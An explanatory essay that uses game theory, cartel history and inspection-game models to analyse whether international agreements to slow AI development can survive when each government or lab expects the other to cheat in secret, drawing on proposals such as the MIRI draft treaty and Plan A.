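# Can AI agreements survive when every party expects some secret cheating?

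## What secret cheating does to an agreement

Hidden defection, or secret cheating, means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. It has always been a problem in agreements between governments to limit weapons or share fishing grounds, because one state can rarely see everything that another does. Some of these agreements have still lasted for decades among members who assumed that others were cheating. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers and some heads of AI companies want the leading developers to agree to limit how fast the technology advances.

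Suppose two governments, A and B, sign such an agreement. Each promises to train no AI model above a certain size and lets the other's inspectors into its large data centres. Each privately assumes the other is hiding something, perhaps a few thousand chips in a military building and a small team that is still working, but neither can prove it. A has to decide whether to leave the agreement, start its own secret programme or carry on as before. If it carries on, it also has to ask whether the agreement still gives it what it signed for.

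### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists describe A's position with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to keep or break a bargain without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the payoffs for the four outcomes, A's first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
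| **A cheats** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 points by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets −1 by complying and 1 by cheating. A therefore gains 2 points by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two governments that reason this way both cheat and get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

The −1 stands for falling behind while honouring the deal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, have roughly estimated how quickly a lead could disappear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reckoned that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

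AI may not fit the table, though. The payoff of 5 is right only if the cheat gets to enjoy the prize, and a government that secretly trains a dangerous model is exposed to the danger too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where a disaster that would ruin both becomes possible once capability runs ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the result might carry over to the United States and China. If it does, each government's view of how dangerous AI is could matter as much as its trust in the other. Secrecy still makes restraint harder to sustain in their model when a firm can hide its progress for a fixed time.

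The table also leaves out time, because A and B choose once and never meet again. Real agreements run for years, so a party that catches the other cheating can withdraw its own cooperation later.

### Suspecting, knowing and answering

At the start, A suspects B only because it believes a state in B's place would keep a reserve. It has no witness and knows of no site. A satellite image of an unexplained power line, or an engineer who defects, could turn the suspicion into knowledge. Such evidence can also be a false alarm, meaning that it points to a violation when none took place. An ordinary data centre with careless paperwork might be enough to cause one. The chance that A notices a given violation within a stated time is the detection probability, which may be low for a small programme.

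How A responds to B's programme is a separate matter from how sure A is about it, since a government can punish a suspected violation and tolerate one that it has on film. Tolerated cheating is cheating that A knows of or assumes and chooses not to punish. A might stay silent because an accusation would reveal how it found out, because it has its own programme to protect, or because it thinks the violation is too small to be worth a quarrel. Answering the cheating means penalising B, for example by publishing the evidence, applying sanctions or resuming the banned work.

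The harm from secret cheating depends on how much each side cheats. In the payoff table, a government that cheats gains 2 and reduces the other side's payoff by 4. Suppose that these effects shrink in proportion to the cheating, and that A and B both run secret programmes at a tenth of full scale. Each then gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, which leaves both with 2.8. That is less than the 3 they would get if neither cheated, but far more than the 1 they would get if the agreement collapsed, so both have good reason to complain and stay in.

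This arithmetic does not apply to a breakout, a violation large enough to give the violator a decisive advantage if nobody answers it in time. A may then have no means left to retaliate. A therefore needs to estimate its response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. A can live with a good deal of suspicion if B's hidden programme would need five years to become dangerous and A would probably notice within two, but not if the programme would need only six months. With AI, a small, steady programme may turn into a breakout without any extra chips, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware.

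### Surviving and working

An agreement can survive without achieving its purpose. Governments A and B might keep theirs in force for twenty years and send inspectors every spring while each trains the forbidden models underground. An agreement can also achieve its purpose and then collapse, for example if it lasts twelve years and safety researchers use that time to solve the problem that worried both governments.

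Longevity is also a poor guide because agreements differ in what political scientists call depth, which is how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement that requires very little can survive almost any amount of cheating, because there is hardly anything to cheat on. A limit on AI training that both governments wanted to exceed would be deep, so the temptation to break it would be strong.

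### What people have proposed

There are two detailed plans for an agreement between states. The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, includes treaty text. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and dangerous AI research, while people could keep using existing models. The halt would last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues think their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but concede that the political will is missing.

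Forecasters at the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Under the plan, the two countries would slow down together but keep developing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a writer who contributed to the plan, says the deal is meant to hold even if each side cheats as hard as it can. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. They would then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. The plan assumes that 1.5 percent of chips stay hidden. It also does not count on the agreement lasting. The post cites arms treaties that lapsed and concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

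Other proposals come from inside the industry and are much looser. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

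On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested setting the limits by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

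Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but had doubts about loss as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A laboratory held to a loss limit could put more effort into that stage and keep making its models more capable. An agreement among parties who expect cheating faces a further difficulty, because each laboratory calculates loss on its own machines, so outsiders would have to take its word or gain access to the model.

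### Why the state-level plans regulate compute

Both plans for states start from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

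To make these limits enforceable, the draft also forbids anyone to gather more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so sixteen running at half their rated speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. A cheat who wanted results sooner would need many more chips and would be more likely to be caught.

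Chips suit this purpose because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies, including Nvidia and China's Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can produce them. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and sales records should help to trace many of the others. Research into better algorithms is harder to trace. The MIRI draft restricts it too, but has to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to detect violations. The small number of researchers makes this easier, as Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

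One weakness of counting chips is that the count becomes less meaningful as algorithms and hardware improve. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, anyone might be able to hide enough computers to do it, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements would then become impossible.

The other is that an inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. Verification, or checking each other's compliance, has to cover both. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, so that neither reveals its secrets. The versions now on the market are probably good enough for commercial models. Harack would not rely on them against a determined attack by the United States or China, and expects a robust system to take a few more years of work. In the meantime,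 the MIRI draft relies on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

### What binds anyone now

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how large a model anyone may train. No government has signed Plan A or the MIRI draft, and the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing would be voluntary. Amodei has since published a second essay that proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

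In May 2026, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The last official one took place in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The agenda includes exchanges on how to test models, but no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

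The one substantive pledge dates from the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US treasury secretary Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Those restrictions bind companies, but the US imposed them unilaterally and can lift them when it likes. The Shenzhen pledge is mutual, but it does not cover training, and Bessent's reported remarks mention no way for either side to check that the other is keeping it.

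## Game theory of cheating that an agreement tolerates

### What repetition changes

Suppose A and B decide every year whether to keep the agreement. Both start by complying, and as soon as either catches the other cheating, both return permanently to unrestricted development. The yearly payoffs are the same as before. Each party gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets −1.

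Future points count for less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 of a point today, a point in two years is worth 0.81, and so on. The discount can reflect impatience, or a one-in-ten chance each year that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. At this rate, 3 points a year forever are worth 30 points today, and 1 point a year forever is worth 10.

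If cheating were always discovered, A would gain 2 points in the year it cheated and lose 2 points in every year after that. The later losses are worth 18 points today, so A would have no reason to cheat.

If secret cheating is detected with probability p each year, the expected loss is 18p, and cheating brings no net gain once 18p reaches 2. A detection probability of one in nine per year is therefore enough to deter it. The same threshold applies to a programme that runs for years, because it faces the same risk each year. At one in nine, its chance of staying hidden for nine years is about 35 percent.

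With these payoffs, the detection probability has to be at least (1 − d)/d to deter cheating, where d is the discount factor. That is one in nineteen when d is 0.95 and one in four when it is 0.8. At 0.5 detection has to be certain, and below 0.5 even certain detection does not deter. A government that expects AI to settle its rivalry with B within a few years has little future cooperation to lose, so its discount factor is in effect low.

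A known end date is even worse. In the last year, neither party has any later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they also have no reason to comply the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start. Plan A's designers expect the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, so it avoids this problem only as long as nobody knows in advance which year will be the last.

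Repetition also does not guarantee good behaviour. If A expects B to cheat every year, A's best reply is to cheat every year too, and B's best reply is then to cheat as A expected.

### Overlooking some of it

Suppose both governments run secret programmes at a fraction x of full scale, and each overlooks the other's. As in the earlier arithmetic, each gains 2x from its own cheating and loses 4x from the other's, so both end up with 3 − 2x.

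If one government abandons restraint altogether while the other stays at x, it gets 5 − 4x that year, which is 2 − 2x more than if it had also stayed at x. If the agreement then ends, its payoff falls from 3 − 2x to 1 in each later year, a loss of 2 − 2x a year. Tolerating some cheating reduces the gain and the yearly loss by the same proportion, so one in nine is still enough.

| Tolerated fraction x | Payoff per year, each side | Value of the agreement | Gain from one year of full cheating | Loss if the agreement ends | Detection probability needed |
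|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 18 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 28 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 in 9 |

The agreement in the last row is as hard to break as the one in the first, but it is worth only 2 points more than no agreement. An observer who counted only the years each agreement lasted would see no difference between them.

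The one-in-nine figure is for a party that goes straight to full cheating. B might instead add a little at a time, and tolerance does make that harder to deter. Suppose B expands its programme by a tenth of full scale. If the two sides tolerate no cheating, the extra tenth gains B 0.2 points and puts 18 at risk, so a detection probability of one in ninety deters it. If they already tolerate half of full scale, the extra tenth still gains 0.2 but puts only 9 at risk, so the probability needed doubles to one in forty-five. Small additions are also the hardest to detect, especially next to a programme that inspectors have learned to ignore. If inspectors cannot detect an extra tenth, B will add it, and so will A, and both will face the same choice again at the new level.

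### When harm jumps

All of this assumes that harm grows in proportion to cheating, which is not true of a breakout. Suppose a hidden programme does proportional harm while it stays below a fifth of full scale, but one that reaches a fifth and goes unnoticed for a year gives its owner a permanent lead. The leader then gets 5 points every year, the other side gets −1, and retaliation no longer has any effect.

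A and B each tolerate a programme of one tenth by the other, so the agreement is worth 28 points to each. B considers doubling its programme to a fifth. If A notices within the year, the agreement ends and B is left with 1 point a year. If A does not notice, B gets 5 points a year for good. B gains by expanding unless the probability of detection is at least five in nine. Under proportional harm, a probability of one in eighty-one would have deterred the same expansion.

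A longer response window makes the inspectors' job easier. If B needed three years at a fifth of full scale to pull ahead, inspectors would have three chances to find the programme, and a detection probability of about one in four per year would give about the same protection.

The jump also changes A's reasons for staying. When harm is proportional to cheating, A can ignore an uncertain report about B, because a mistake would do little damage. Here a mistake would lose A everything the agreement was meant to secure. If A thinks B has more than a one-in-ten chance of breaking out in any given year, A does better to leave, even though B may be doing no more than A has agreed to overlook. This assumes that A can compete outside the agreement. If it cannot, leaving does not help, and A still faces the risk.

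### Punishing the innocent

The example has so far assumed that every detection is correct. Real evidence produces false alarms, so an agreement that ends permanently at the first alarm will eventually end even if nobody cheats. With one false alarm every twenty years on average, A and B's agreement is worth 23.8 points instead of 30 when neither cheats. Cheating also becomes more tempting, because a government that may lose the agreement anyway has less to lose by breaking it. To deter cheating in the example, the chance that it sets off the alarm would have to be about 21 percent, up from 11 percent.

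Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a group can sustain an agreement despite this problem. They studied a cartel whose members promise to limit output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce. They can all see the market price, but it falls both when a firm overproduces and when customers buy less.

The cartel members agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they all produce the restricted amount. When the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then resume the restricted amount. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes such a price war more likely. The scheme works if the extra profit from producing slightly more is exactly offset by the expected loss from the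 added risk of a price war.

Nobody in the model ever cheats, yet price wars keep breaking out. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce, so it knows that a low price means weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and the next low price would come from cheating. A single firm would also only hurt itself by holding back while the others flood the market.

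Green and Porter give the example of an industry that checks its prices weekly. Each week there is a 2.5 percent chance that the price falls below the trigger and sets off a ten-week price war, so the industry has about one price war a year. These figures are close to those Porter estimated for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars hold a cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was falling apart.

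A and B do better to suspend the agreement after an alarm than to end it. If the false alarm rate stays at one in twenty and real cheating sets off the alarm half the time, a four-year suspension is long enough to deter cheating. The agreement is then worth 27.3 points, compared with 23.8 if the first alarm ended it. Green and Porter also mention a finding from a companion article by Porter that cartel members do best to aim for somewhat less than the full monopoly profit, because a smaller temptation to cheat can be deterred with fewer and shorter price wars. The equivalent for a treaty is a shallower agreement with fewer interruptions.

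Two of the model's conditions are hard to meet between governments. First, everybody must see the same signal. A price is public, but A's evidence about B may come from a spy whom A cannot mention, so if A suspended the agreement in response, B would see that as the first breach. Second, each side must be willing to punish a partner it believes to be innocent. A leader in that position would be under great pressure to talk and carry on, and if both sides expect that, the threat of punishment is not credible. Even in the laboratory, players in the experiment *Collusion with secret price cuts* mostly settled on the single-round outcome and did not use trigger strategies.

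### How often to forgive

Parties can also limit the damage from false alarms by responding mildly and sometimes not responding at all. The best-known mild response is tit-for-tat, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the other did last. It works well as long as nobody makes a mistake. But if A wrongly concludes that B cheated last year, A cheats in reply, B cheats the year after in response, and the two take turns punishing each other until another mistake happens to interrupt them.

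Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that mistakes do severe damage however rare they are. According to Grim's (1996) account of the result in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, two tit-for-tat players earn, in the long run, only what they would have earned by choosing at random. With A and B's payoffs, that is 2 points a year, a third less than the 3 they get from steady compliance.

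Molander's remedy was generosity: always return cooperation, but let some defections go unpunished. The question is how many. Too little forgiveness leaves the feuds running, and too much invites exploitation. The safe maximum is the smaller of two numbers, which the game theory software library egttools computes from the payoffs as

1 − (T − R)/(R − S)  and  (R − P)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff for cheating a partner who complies (5), R for mutual compliance (3), P for mutual cheating (1) and S for complying while the other cheats (−1).

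The first number applies to a player who cheats once and then complies again. It gains 2 points by cheating, but if the other side retaliates, it gets −1 the next year instead of 3, a loss of 4. Cheating once therefore brings no net gain as long as retaliation follows at least half the time. The second number applies to a player who always cheats. It gets 5 in the years after a forgiven offence and 1 in the others, which averages no more than 3 as long as the other side forgives at most half of its offences. Both numbers come to one half here, so A can safely forgive half of the violations.

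The answer depends on the payoffs. Grim used 5, 3 and 1, with 0 for the exploited party, which gives a limit of one third. A simulated population in which everyone meets everyone else evolves to about that level. When Grim placed the players on a grid, where they met only their neighbours and copied the most successful one, the best rate of forgiveness rose to two thirds. It would be rash to apply that result to two governments, because it concerns populations. Discounting lowers the safe rate of forgiveness, since retaliation comes a year late. At a discount factor of 0.9, A can safely forgive four violations in nine.

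Having several disputes with the same rival also lowers the limit. A and B may be quarrelling over trade as well, for example, and carry the bad temper of one dispute into the other. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* found that when players' separate games influence one another, cooperators have to be less generous to hold out against players who always defect.

Secrecy matters more than any of these adjustments. The limit of one half applies to players who notice every defection, including the ones they forgive. A violation that A never notices goes unpunished, just like one that A forgives, so both count toward the limit. If A detects half of B's violations, it is already at the limit and has to retaliate for every one it finds. If A detects eight in ten, it can forgive three in eight of those. If it detects one in nine, a single year of retaliation will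 not deter B. In the first example, a detection probability of one in nine was enough only because the penalty was the permanent end of the agreement. Weaker verification therefore requires harsher penalties, which make every false alarm more damaging.

### Cheating as part of the bargain

Members of real cartels cheat on purpose, and the others often let them. This differs from Green and Porter's model, in which nobody cheats, and from Molander's, in which the defections that need forgiving are accidents. The best record of this tolerance comes from the Sugar Institute, an association through which American sugar refiners kept prices up in the 1920s and 1930s. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses evidence from the Institute's antitrust case to reconstruct how it worked.

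Rather than simply fixing a price, the refiners made their business practices uniform so that a secret discount would stand out. They met regularly and spent much of the time discussing what the rules meant and whether someone had broken them. A refiner could explain an unusual move before the others took it for cheating. Some refiners did cheat, and the others confirmed it, but retaliation was limited, partly because of the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

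Bernheim and Madsen (2017), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, address the two facts in this record that standard models cannot explain: cartel members cheat deliberately, and the others often do nothing even after finding out. In the standard model, a threat strong enough to hold the cartel together is also strong enough to prevent all cheating. Bernheim and Madsen propose a theory in which members undercut one another and take each other's customers in equilibrium, a state in which no member can do better by changing course alone. This cheating can therefore occur even when the cartel is not failing.

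The game between A and B shows one way in which deliberate cheating can become normal. Suppose inspectors can never see a programme smaller than a tenth of full scale. A promise to run no secret programme then cannot be enforced, because each side can gain an extra 0.2 points a year by cheating without risk. Both cheat, and both expect the other to. The best agreement they can enforce is worth 28 points to each side, with each hiding a programme a tenth of full scale. If an engineer then defects from B and proves that B's programme exists, A learns only what it had already assumed, and ending the agreement would cut A's prospects from 28 points to 10. A therefore has reason to save its response for evidence that B's programme is much larger than a tenth of full scale.

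Some cheating can be necessary to keep monitoring going. Suppose farmers share a canal and take water in turns. The farmer whose turn it is can take more than the allotted share. Those waiting can check, but checking takes time. If nobody ever stole, nobody would bother to check, and stealing would then be safe. When checking takes time or effort, theft therefore tends to settle at some rate above zero.

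Suppose checking takes an hour, and catching a thief saves a neighbour water worth ten hours of work. Checking is worthwhile only if theft happens in at least one irrigation turn in ten. Below that rate the neighbours stay at home, and theft rises again. They can lower the theft rate by making checking quicker, for instance by scheduling turns so that the next farmer is already at the gate when the previous turn ends.

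Such systems can still be stable. Ostrom (1990) argued that people who share a resource can set up lasting institutions to govern it themselves, contrary to economists who thought only private ownership or outside force could prevent overuse. An AI agreement would also have no outside force to enforce it. Its inspectors would depend on budgets that legislatures renew, and legislatures might be most likely to cut those budgets after a decade in which the inspectors found no violations.

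Game theorists find the same balance between cheating and checking in one-shot inspection games. An important difference is that cheating on an AI agreement could give one party lasting control over the others, whereas a farmer who takes too much water one week does not gain control of the canal.

### Breaking the rules openly

If some breaches are bound to happen, the parties can write a permitted form of breach into the agreement. An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend some of its obligations without violating or leaving the agreement. Nearly all trade agreements have one. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments want them.

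Trade agreements include escape clauses because governments are uncertain about their future politics at home. A government might sign an agreement in good faith, then find five years later that imports threaten an industry whose support it needs. Without an escape clause, it must either lose that support or break the agreement. With one, it can protect the industry for a while, pay a penalty such as compensation to the exporting country, and then return to its obligations with its reputation intact. The other members tolerate this because they may need the clause themselves.

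If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments will invoke it all the time and the agreement will achieve little, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement instead. In A and B's game, each government normally gains 2 points from a year of full cheating, so the penalty has to be more than 2 or both would use the clause every year. Occasionally, a crisis makes a year of unrestricted development worth far more to one of them, say 25 points. If every breach were detected, that government would lose 18 points by breaking the agreement, so it would accept any penalty below 18 to stay in.

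Rosendorff and Milner assume that breaches are visible, which suits tariffs. If breaches can be hidden, a government in crisis can also breach secretly and avoid the penalty for an open breach. If the probability of detection is p, the expected cost of a secret breach is 18p points. When p is one in nine, that cost is only 2 points, and no penalty for an open breach is both high enough to discourage routine use and low enough to make openness attractive. When p is one in two, the cost is 9 points, and any penalty between 2 and 9 would work. An agreement therefore needs better verification to bring cheating into the open than to deter it in ordinary years.

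The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, suggest where in that range to set the price. They argue that a state that breaks a rule should pay for the harm its breach does to others but face no further punishment. States would then break rules only when they gain more than others lose. In A and B's game, the other side loses 4 points from a year of full cheating, so the price would be 4, and governments would pay it openly if the detection probability were at least two in nine.

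Rosendorff and Milner concede that escape clauses, by permitting breaches, are likely to make a trade agreement less credible and reduce the amount of trade it frees. But they argue that a government that accepts the penalty for using a clause signals that it intends to comply in future, and that the realistic alternative is often no agreement. Governments bargain harder over a rule they expect to live under for a long time, and a clause that lets them adjust later lowers the stakes of the first negotiation.

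Posner and Sykes reject the claims that breaches damage a state's reputation and that law loses its legitimacy when states violate it. Their position is easier to defend for tariffs than for weapons. A country that loses export sales for a year can be compensated afterwards, but nobody could collect 4 points in compensation from a rival that had used the year to break out. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT) agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clauses. In an AI agreement, such a clause could reasonably cover registering chips late or briefly running a data centre above its permitted size, provided the party gave notice and inspectors were present. It could not cover a training run that might bring its owner near the threshold.

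## Inspection games and the standard of adequate verification

The examples with A and B took the detection probability as given. In practice it depends on how often A sends inspectors. A has the same problem as the farmers on the canal, because inspections cost money and achieve nothing if B complies. Game theorists began working on this problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). They call their model an inspection game.

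### Why some cheating remains

Suppose that each year A decides whether to inspect a site in B's territory, and B decides whether to break the agreement there. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. An inspection costs A an amount c. If B is cheating, the inspectors always find out, which spares A a loss of a. B gains d if it cheats and no inspectors come, and loses b if they catch it. (Here d is a gain, not a discount factor.)

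In this example, c is 1 and a is 10. B's payoffs come from the repeated game, where B gained 2 points from a year of full cheating but lost 18 if A caught it and the agreement ended, a net loss of 16. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −16 |
| **A does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

Neither the inspector nor the inspected party can settle on one course, because cheating prompts inspections and compliance makes them pointless. The only stable outcome is for each to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

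A loses 1 point by inspecting, whatever B does, and loses 10 by not inspecting when B cheats. A is therefore indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when B cheats one year in ten (c/a). B is indifferent between cheating and complying when A inspects one year in nine (d/(d + b)), because eight gains of 2 then balance one loss of 16. One in nine is also the detection probability that deterred cheating in the repeated game, since B faces the same gamble in both.

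If the governments agree on a heavier penalty, so that B loses 32 when A catches it, A needs to inspect only one year in seventeen to keep B from profiting, but B still cheats one year in ten. If B cheated any less, A would stop inspecting, and cheating would be safe however harsh the penalty. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police, and argued that a government that wants less crime has to change what the police gain and lose. The equivalent for an arms agreement is to make inspections cheaper. If an inspection cost A half as much, B would cheat one year in twenty.

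People do not follow this logic exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version in which some could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. A theft earned the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83 percent to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Instead, it reduced both, and inspections fell by less than predicted. When Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the reward for inspectors, theft fell as predicted, but inspections also rose, which the theory does not predict. Harsher penalties may therefore deter governments somewhat more than the theory implies, though governments with analysts to work out the other side's incentives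 may follow the theory more closely than laboratory volunteers do.

Real inspectors also miss violations, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes this in the game. If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, it is worth half as much to A, and B cheats one year in five. A also has to inspect twice as often, two years in nine. If inspections catch fewer than one violation in nine, B will cheat even if A inspects every year.

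False alarms have a similar effect to inspection costs. Suppose that inspections are free and catch half of all violations, but one in ten visits to an innocent site produces a false alarm, and A loses 5 points each time through embarrassment and lost goodwill. By Avenhaus's formula, B then cheats about one year in eleven. If B cheated less, A would do better not to inspect than to risk accusing an innocent partner.

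### Committing to a published rate

In the basic game, A loses an average of 1 point a year, whether it inspects or runs a one-in-ten risk of losing 10. It can do much better by announcing in advance that it will inspect one year in nine, or very slightly more often, and choosing the years by a lottery that both governments can watch. B then has nothing to gain by cheating, so it complies. Because A inspects only about one year in nine, its average loss falls from 1 point to about 0.11.

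Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey, treats it as one of the field's main ideas, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces it to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The inspection rate is practically the same as before, but A can no longer react to B's good behaviour by inspecting less, so occasional cheating by B is no longer needed to keep A inspecting.

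A's promise to inspect is hard to keep because, once B complies, every inspection wastes A's money in the short run. A therefore needs a treaty that fixes the number of visits, or an inspectorate whose budget does not depend on finding anything. The inspector can also commit to how it tests evidence. In Avenhaus's version, it announces how sensitive its tests will be, choosing the lowest sensitivity at which the other side has no reason to cheat. In this model, no violations occur, but the inspector has to accept some false alarms.

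To set a published inspection rate, A also has to know what B stands to gain from cheating. If cheating were worth 4 points to B instead of 2, A would have to inspect one year in five. If A kept to one year in nine, B could expect to profit from cheating. This is a serious problem for AI because a new algorithm could raise the value of a hidden data centre within months.

### Militarily significant violations

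During the Cold War, American arms controllers considered verification adequate if it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the distinction behind this standard, between Soviet cheating that could threaten American security and cheating that only cast doubt on the honesty of the Soviet leadership. Washington could complain about both, but its verification had to be reliable only for cheating that could change the military balance.

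The standard fits the earlier breakout example, in which a hidden programme of a tenth of full scale was tolerable but one of a fifth gave its owner a permanent lead after three years. A's inspectors therefore need to catch only the larger programme, but they have less than three years to find it because A needs time to respond. If A needs a year to restart its own work and catch up, the inspectors have two chances instead of three, and the detection probability they need rises from about one in four per year to about one in three.

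*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets much the same standard for AI. It calls for warning signs that are "early" and "reliable", where "early" means before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

The nuclear record suggests that governments can meet such a standard. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking weapons limits, test bans and the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at first concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Every programme it missed either came to light or ended before it produced a bomb, so the cheating was still discovered in time by the strict wording of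 the standard. But Iraq came close enough to a bomb that governments greatly strengthened the inspections. This record also covers only the violations that somebody eventually found.

Parties find it harder to settle which violations are significant when an agreement has many members. Roberts points out that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. A hidden AI programme might divide states in the same way if some of them thought it threatened only its owner's main rival.

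### After detection

Detecting a violation in time is of no use if nobody responds to it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and again in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection would not deter a violator who expected to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

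Iklé went through the possible responses to a violation and doubted most of them. International condemnation fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions are hard to keep up because they may put the injured country's other policies at risk. The injured country can also take what Iklé called restorative measures, which bring the military balance back to where it would have been without the agreement. But Iklé argued that a violator then has nothing to lose by trying.

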